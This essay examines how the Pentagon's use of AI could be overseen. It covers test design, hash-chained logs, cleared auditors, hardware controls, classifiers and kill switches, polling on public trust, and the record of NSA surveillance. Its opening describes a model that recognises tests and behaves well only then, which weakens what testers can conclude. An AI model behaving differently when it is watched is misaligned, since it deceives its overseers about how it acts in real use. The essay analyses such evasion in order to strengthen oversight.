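Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 30 of 300 clean trials then provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Testers would not know this had happened, because they cannot reliably tell which tests the model recognised.

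The Pentagon has an advantage over the developers because it could build tests from real prompts on its own networks, with the original files and the usual clutter, and mix them into ordinary work. These would be much harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented scenarios. However, only people with clearances could run or inspect them, so they would not necessarily improve the evidence available to anyone outside the Pentagon.

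### Tamper-evident logs

Tests can only predict how a system will behave, so an inspector also needs a record of what it did. A useful log would show which version of the model ran, what the user asked, what came back and what a person then approved. Users could later delete an embarrassing entry, but there is a well-known way to expose that:

1. The computer turns each entry into a short code. Changing a single letter of the entry would produce a completely different code.
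2. It includes the previous entry's code when it calculates the next one, so each code depends on everything before it.
3. At the end of each day, the Pentagon gives the latest code to someone outside, such as a congressional committee. The code reveals practically nothing about the entries.
4. A year later, an inspector with a clearance recalculates the codes. If someone has altered entry 4,000 out of 10,000, the codes no longer match from that point on.

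Such a log would reveal later tampering. It would also settle basic questions of fact, such as whether the Pentagon had used AI in the reported strikes in Iraq in 2024, which the Pentagon itself could not determine.

The log would miss anything that users did outside the system, and it would also preserve any lie they entered. If the analyst labels the Ohio phones as foreign, the log will show a lawful search of foreign data, with every code in order. An inspector could discover the lie only by tracing the data back to the company that sold it.

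### Cleared outside auditors

Someone has to read the log. OpenAI's engineers have clearances, and under the February amendment they can work in combatant commands, close to operations. They could well notice a unit using a model to pick targets without review. But they would miss anything that happened in rooms they could not enter, and their employer profits from the contract. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and called for independent assessment. She was discussing forecasts of risk, but an engineer who found a violation by the customer would face the same conflict.

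The government has some testers outside the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Pentagon could learn a good deal about a model from these tests, but they cannot show what an officer does with it after release. A separate voluntary programme under a June 2026 order on cybersecurity is less independent, because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, runs it. Semafor reported that the White House discussed a framework for assessing models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge how demanding the assessments are.

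An auditor can check a random sample of approvals instead of reading them all. If 1% of 10,000 approvals broke a rule, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them only 39% of the time, but a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time. This is another use of the rule of three. The auditor would need the authority to choose the sample, since a unit that picked its own 300 approvals would naturally pick ones that followed the rules.

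In October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported mandatory annual independent audits, Broadband Breakfast reports. But if a military wants each new model within a month of its release, a yearly auditor could easily examine a version that nobody uses any more. The auditor would have to check the log throughout the year, or at least learn which versions the military had adopted and dropped.

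### Hardware that restricts where a model runs

OpenAI's cloud-only rule depends on nobody copying the model onto other machines. Hardware could enforce such a rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which a sealed case holds the AI chip and a second processor that controls everything going in and out. The developer encrypts the model so that only approved chips can run it, and only with the required safeguards switched on. If someone forces the case open, the chip erases its secret keys. The second processor could also report the chip's approximate location, or confirm which safeguards were active without revealing the user's prompts.

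This would detect or prevent a copy of the model on an unapproved drone. It would miss the data-centre model that sends coordinates to other drones, because that model would be in its approved location. It would also miss small models on ordinary chips, which interceptors and drones are more likely to use. The designers concede that early versions may have to compromise on security, so an army could not buy a finished product today. They regard checks on the configuration of weapons themselves as even more speculative.

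### The power to stop an operation

The hardware's designers also suggest that each chip might have to install a software update about every three months or stop working. The updates would keep the chip's rules current, but whoever issues them could disable the chip by withholding them. A headquarters that lost contact with the issuer during a long war could also lose its AI.

Any outsider who can enforce a limit has some version of this power. A classifier that blocks forbidden requests can also block permitted ones by mistake, and when forbidden requests are rare, most of the blocks will be mistakes. Suppose users send a million prompts a day and ten of them are forbidden. A very good classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks only one permitted prompt in a thousand. It will still block about 1,000 permitted prompts a day, so more than 99% of its blocks will interrupt legitimate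 work, some of which might be urgent.

The Pentagon's choice of supplier is odd in this respect. Emil Michael accused Anthropic of being able to interfere with Claude during an operation, which it could not do. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update its classifiers, which sounds much closer to the power Michael feared. The blacked-out section on oversight may limit how OpenAI can use that power. Trump's June order also forbids vendors to block or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If that applies to classifiers, OpenAI would need the Pentagon's permission to tighten the limits they are supposed to place on its use of the system.

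People disagree about whether outsiders need an off-switch. OpenAI told California's governor that it supported "effective shutdown controls", but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant in a November paper, according to Broadband Breakfast. Her argument was about AI in general. The case against an outside switch is stronger on a battlefield, because an enemy might find a way to use it.

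### Checking after the event

Reviewing logs after an operation cannot interrupt it. The same classifier could run without blocking anything, as Claude Gov's monitor does, and send its 1,009 daily alerts to reviewers with clearances. If each alert took five minutes to review, 11 people could get through them in a working day. False alarms would take up some of the reviewers' time but would not delay anyone in combat. The June order would not prevent this, because the reviewers would be unable to disable or change the model.

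Pentagon officials may object even to this. They told Axios in February that the military could not argue with Anthropic over individual uses "before or after the fact". The objection is reasonable when applied to a company, since Anthropic has no authority to judge a military operation. It is much weaker when applied to an inspector general or a congressional committee, which already review operations after they end. Some officers might hesitate more if they knew that a stranger would read their prompts, but a little hesitation may be useful before they approve a doubtful strike.

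The greater problem is that the review may come too late or lead to nothing. More than four months after the Minab school strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, even though the strike was public knowledge. Reviewers would need a deadline and would have to send their report to someone outside the command.

The value of a late check also depends on the limit being enforced. Late checks work fairly well for surveillance, because an analyst who builds illegal profiles of Americans usually does so over months, and an inspector who finds them in the second month can have them destroyed. They work less well for weapons, because a review after a mistaken strike may prevent more deaths, but only testing beforehand, or an operator with the time and means to stop the weapon, could have prevented the strike itself.

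## How trust in defence oversight is measured

Most people never see the evidence from checks on classified networks. Public argument about defence oversight therefore often focuses on how much people trust the military, which is far easier to measure.

### Trust and trustworthiness

People's trust in an institution may not match its trustworthiness, which is the trust its record justifies. A soldier may trust a drone that nobody has tested properly, and a voter may distrust an honest inspector because she dislikes the president who appointed him.

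In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill considers three common views misconceived: that trust has greatly declined, that people should have more of it, and that society should rebuild it. More trust is better only if the people who receive it deserve it.

O'Neill writes that people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters" to place trust sensibly. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study for Britain's assessment of university research, quotes this test. For battlefield AI, competence includes knowing how often a weapon will fail. Honesty means reporting the failures to someone who can act on them. Reliability means keeping to a limit even when it becomes inconvenient. An institution can have one of these qualities without the others. The Army researchers who warned about Patriot's automatic mode were competent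 and honest, but the Army could not be relied on to act on their warnings.

The words "in the relevant matters" are important too. An air force may be superb at flying and still be poor at judging software.

### Confidence in the military

Gallup asks Americans every year how much confidence "you, yourself, have" in a list of institutions. Of the 1,001 adults it telephoned on June 1–15, 2026, 35% had "a great deal" of confidence in the military and 26% had "quite a lot", according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). The combined 61% compares with 20% for large technology companies and 9% for Congress, so the military would be chosen over both if public confidence decided who should limit military AI.

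A newer survey seems to show much lower trust. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), carried out just after the November midterm elections, found that the share of Americans with a great deal of trust and confidence in the military was the lowest since the series began. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reported that the share had fallen from 70% in 2018 to 41%. The military was still the most trusted institution on the institute's list.

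Gallup's headline figure combines its two most positive answers, while the Reagan figure of 41% counts only the most positive one, which 35% chose in Gallup's poll. Gallup's combined figure has stayed between 60% and 62% since 2023, but the Reagan figure fell by eight points in the past year. Both trends could be right if people moved from the most positive answer to the next one down, or if opinion worsened between June and November.

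Neither survey reveals much about how the Pentagon behaves. In Gallup's poll, 88% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats had confidence in the military, although both groups were rating the same armed forces in the same two weeks. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* concludes that Americans' confidence now varies with who holds power. The next change of president could therefore shift these numbers considerably without any change in how safe weapons are.

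### Polls on who should set the limits

Several pollsters asked more specific questions when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public. The table shows how respondents split when they had to choose between a company's limits and what the military or government wanted.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | For the company's limits | For the military or government | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
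| Morning Consult, February 25 | 1,976 adults | 53%: companies may restrict use | 29%: companies must give the military full access | 18% |
| ARI, March 6–8 | 2,200 adults | 41%: the government should negotiate limits or safeguards | 28%: it should compel the company or ban it from business | 31% not sure |
| The Economist/YouGov, March 6–9 | 1,563 adult citizens | 44%: companies may restrict use | 25%: the military may use AI "any way it wants" | 32% not sure |
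| Change Research, March 8–12, general question | 1,541 registered voters | 42%: the company decides | 17%: the military may use any important American technology | 23% compromise |
| Change Research, same voters, naming Anthropic and Hegseth | 1,541 registered voters | 47% | 31% | 21% not sure |

The figures come from Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), The Economist/YouGov (2026) and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). In all four polls more people took the company's side, so that result seems fairly solid, but whether the company had a majority depended on the question.

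In Change Research's polling, support for the military's side rose by 14 points when the question described the real dispute and named Hegseth. That question also had no compromise option, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from Hegseth's name. Party loyalty played a part, as 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Voters from military families leaned towards Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

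Answers also varied with the question in other surveys. In the Morning Consult poll, 67% agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products even if the government disagrees. That fell to 53% when the alternative was giving the military full access for national security. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a poll of 1,251 likely voters on March 6–8, in which 53% opposed letting the government compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations. Opposition rose to 66% when the purpose was analysing Americans' personal data.

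Poll answers about surveillance are especially sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults on March 19–23, found 45% in favour of the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes" and 44% against. When ARI's pollsters asked whether the government should be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", only 24% said yes. Both phrases could describe the same program, though the Pentagon would be likely to use the first and its critics the second.

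The polls are also too imprecise to settle the main dispute over weapons. About 75% of ARI's sample agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", and 72% wanted a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system could kill. These rules are very different, and Directive 3000.09 requires only the first kind. Most people apparently support each rule when they don't have to choose between them.

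New information changes opinions too:

- In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when people considered a rival country building them first, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).
- In the 2025 Reagan survey, support for putting more AI into military systems rose from 27% to 38% after people heard that experts thought it could give the United States an advantage, according to Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways From the Reagan National Defense Survey*.
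- At the University of Maryland, CISSM showed people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons before asking for their view. Afterwards 74% favoured the treaty, with almost no difference between the parties.

The Maryland method is the most useful of these because its respondents heard both sides. Most respondents to the spring polls had little information. In late February, 56% of Morning Consult's sample had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, and the spring polls all came before the courts' final rulings.

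Morning Consult also asked whom people trusted most on decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, ahead of the military and AI companies with 14% each, while 25% were not sure. This result is compatible with Gallup's 61%, because someone can have confidence in the military and still prefer a scientific board to make these decisions. It shows that general confidence in the military is a poor guide to trust in it on AI.

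The September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This doesn't show whether people want the same for the Pentagon.

Polls are good evidence of what citizens want, which matters when Congress decides whether to forbid a use of battlefield AI. But they are nearly useless for judging whether a weapon works or officials have kept a promise, because hardly any respondents would know.

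### What auditors have found

Auditors examine records, so their findings are much more direct evidence about trustworthiness. GAO has the advantage of working for Congress rather than the defence secretary, but it can only recommend changes.

An auditor of military AI needs a list of the systems in use and a standard to judge them by, and the Pentagon has been slow to produce either. GAO reported in 2022 that the department was still compiling an inventory of its AI projects, and in 2023 that it had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Outsiders still have no right to a full list. The ACLU and CDT point out in a brief to the D.C. Circuit, filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), that national security uses of AI "need not be publicly inventoried".

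GAO's recent work has concentrated on testing. As of August 2026, all 13 of its recommendations from December 2025 were still open. Eight months is not long for a large department to rewrite its policies, and GAO usually waits four years before calculating what share of its recommendations an agency has carried out. If all 13 were still open in December 2029, that would be much stronger evidence that the Pentagon ignores its auditors.

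Counting how many recommendations an agency has carried out can also mislead. Rewriting a manual and hiring 40 testers each count as one, so an agency could carry out 12 of 13 recommendations and still omit the most important.

By O'Neill's test, the Pentagon's best-known audit is only weak evidence about whether its engineers can tell a safe drone from a dangerous one. In December 2025 the department failed this full financial audit for the eighth year running. This is a serious bookkeeping failure, and a department that cannot account for its spare parts may also lose track of its software.

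The Pentagon's inspector general has better access to secrets than most outsiders but less independence than GAO. The law lets the defence secretary stop an audit to protect national security, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. Presidents can also fire inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Robert Storch, then the Pentagon's inspector general, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

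In December 2025 the Pentagon inspector general's office reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken Pentagon rules by using his own phone and Signal to send details of planned air strikes, which could have endangered American pilots. Publishing such a finding about his own boss showed that the inspector general still had real independence. However, members of Congress had asked for the investigation after a journalist revealed the messages, so it would have been hard to bury. The case is weaker evidence of how the office would handle a secret targeting program that nobody outside has heard of, because if an inspector general quietly decides not to audit such a program, there is no report for anyone to judge.

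### The surveillance record

Surveillance, mainly by the Pentagon's NSA, offers the longest record of what happens when an agency promises to stay within the law but interprets it in secret.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress let the government demand business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism or foreign intelligence investigation. From 2006 the government used this law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, to collect records of nearly every phone call to, from or within the United States. The records showed who had called whom, when, and for how long, but not what was said. According to the ACLU and CDT, the government reasoned that all the records were relevant because a small fraction might one day help an investigation. Representative James Sensenbrenner, one of the law's main drafters, later objected that an ordinary subpoena could never have been so broad.

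The public learned of this interpretation when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it in June 2013. Until then, a voter who read the statute could not have guessed what it permitted. Officials could truthfully say that everyone they had asked considered the program lawful.

Besides consulting their own lawyers, officials had gone to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Its judges approved the collection and renewed it about every 90 days, but the court did not write a full explanation of why the program was legal until August 2013. The judges were independent and had access to secrets, but they heard only from the government. A military AI inspector with a security clearance could have the same problem if only the Pentagon's lawyers explained the law to him.

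The court was more effective at enforcing its own rules once it learned that the NSA had broken them. It had allowed analysts to search the records only for numbers with a reasonable, specific link to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been automatically checking new records against an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the NSA seek the court's permission for individual searches.

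This episode supports both sides of the argument about internal oversight. Government lawyers found the violation and reported it, although the report was embarrassing and the public knew nothing about the program. But the violation had lasted more than two and a half years, and in that time the government repeatedly described the searches to the court inaccurately. The NSA's inspector general also told Congress in 2013 that he had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of surveillance since 2003, some of which involved employees looking up partners or former partners.

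In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, published a review of the phone program. Three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the collection. The board found no case where the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also saw no evidence of bad faith by the officials who ran it. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2015 that the law did not allow the program. Congress passed a law in June to end it, which took effect that November.

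The board's two findings are compatible because internal overseers were reasonably good at catching people who broke the rules as the government understood them, but did not correct that understanding. An official could be honest, follow every instruction and still take part in a program that the law did not permit. By O'Neill's test, the NSA's staff would do fairly well on honesty, but the system as a whole would do badly on reliability.

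A clean compliance record for military AI can be less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers secretly decide that a model may profile Americans if the data came from a commercial broker. An inspector who checked 300 searches against that decision could correctly report no violations, even if a court would have forbidden all 300.

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to obtain a week's worth of a suspect's phone-location records. According to the ACLU and CDT, the Pentagon says this ruling does not require its agencies to get a court order before buying commercial data, and its intelligence manual counts information that anyone can buy as "publicly available". Both positions may be legally defensible, since the Court did not rule on purchases. But they show why Anthropic wanted an explicit ban on mass surveillance rather than relying on "all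 lawful uses".

The ACLU and CDT also describe how officials have used words such as "incidental" and "unintentional". A law known as Section 702 lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government has nearly 300,000 targets under this law and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in touch with the targets. It calls its collection of Americans' messages incidental, but it keeps them for years and its analysts can search them. This history supports the lawyers' concern about the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's amended terms.

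The two groups are advocates, and they chose the worst examples. Agencies have presumably also rejected many doubtful ideas that the public never heard about. Still, the examples are hard to dismiss, because a government board and a federal court reached the same conclusion about the phone records. The board has been less able to repeat such work since January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum.

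### Evidence that could change a reader's mind

A result should change someone's view of the Pentagon only if a less trustworthy Pentagon would probably have produced a different result. Confidence polls fail this test because a good advertising campaign or a popular president could raise the numbers regardless of what testers were finding. The number of violations an agency reports about itself is also hard to interpret. If it rises from 20 to 60 in a year, the staff may be breaking more rules, or the lawyers may be getting better at noticing violations.

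A separate search by an outsider is more informative, because its list of violations can be compared with the internal reviewers' list. Suppose the Pentagon's reviewers find 40 improper uses of a targeting program, and a GAO team that hasn't seen their list finds 30. If 24 of GAO's 30 are also on the Pentagon's list, the internal reviewers are probably catching about 80% of violations, which should impress a critic. If only 6 are, they are probably catching about 20%, and there may be around 200 violations in all. That should worry a supporter of the Pentagon, even though its reviewers reported everything they found.

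The method works only if the two teams use different sources of evidence, because missing the same violations would make the internal reviewers look better than they are. The teams would also need to agree on what counts as a violation, so GAO, and preferably the public, would have to be able to see the legal interpretation.

Published answers to awkward questions would be good evidence too. If the Pentagon released its full findings on the Minab school strike, including who bypassed the warnings and why, sceptics would have fair reason to think it more honest. The annual reports to Congress on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect if they showed that reviewers had rejected some designs or sent them back. If reviewers approved 50 weapons out of 50, the services might be submitting only excellent designs, or nobody might be prepared to refuse one. The reasons given for each approval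 and the weapons' failure rates after they reached the troops would help show which explanation was right.
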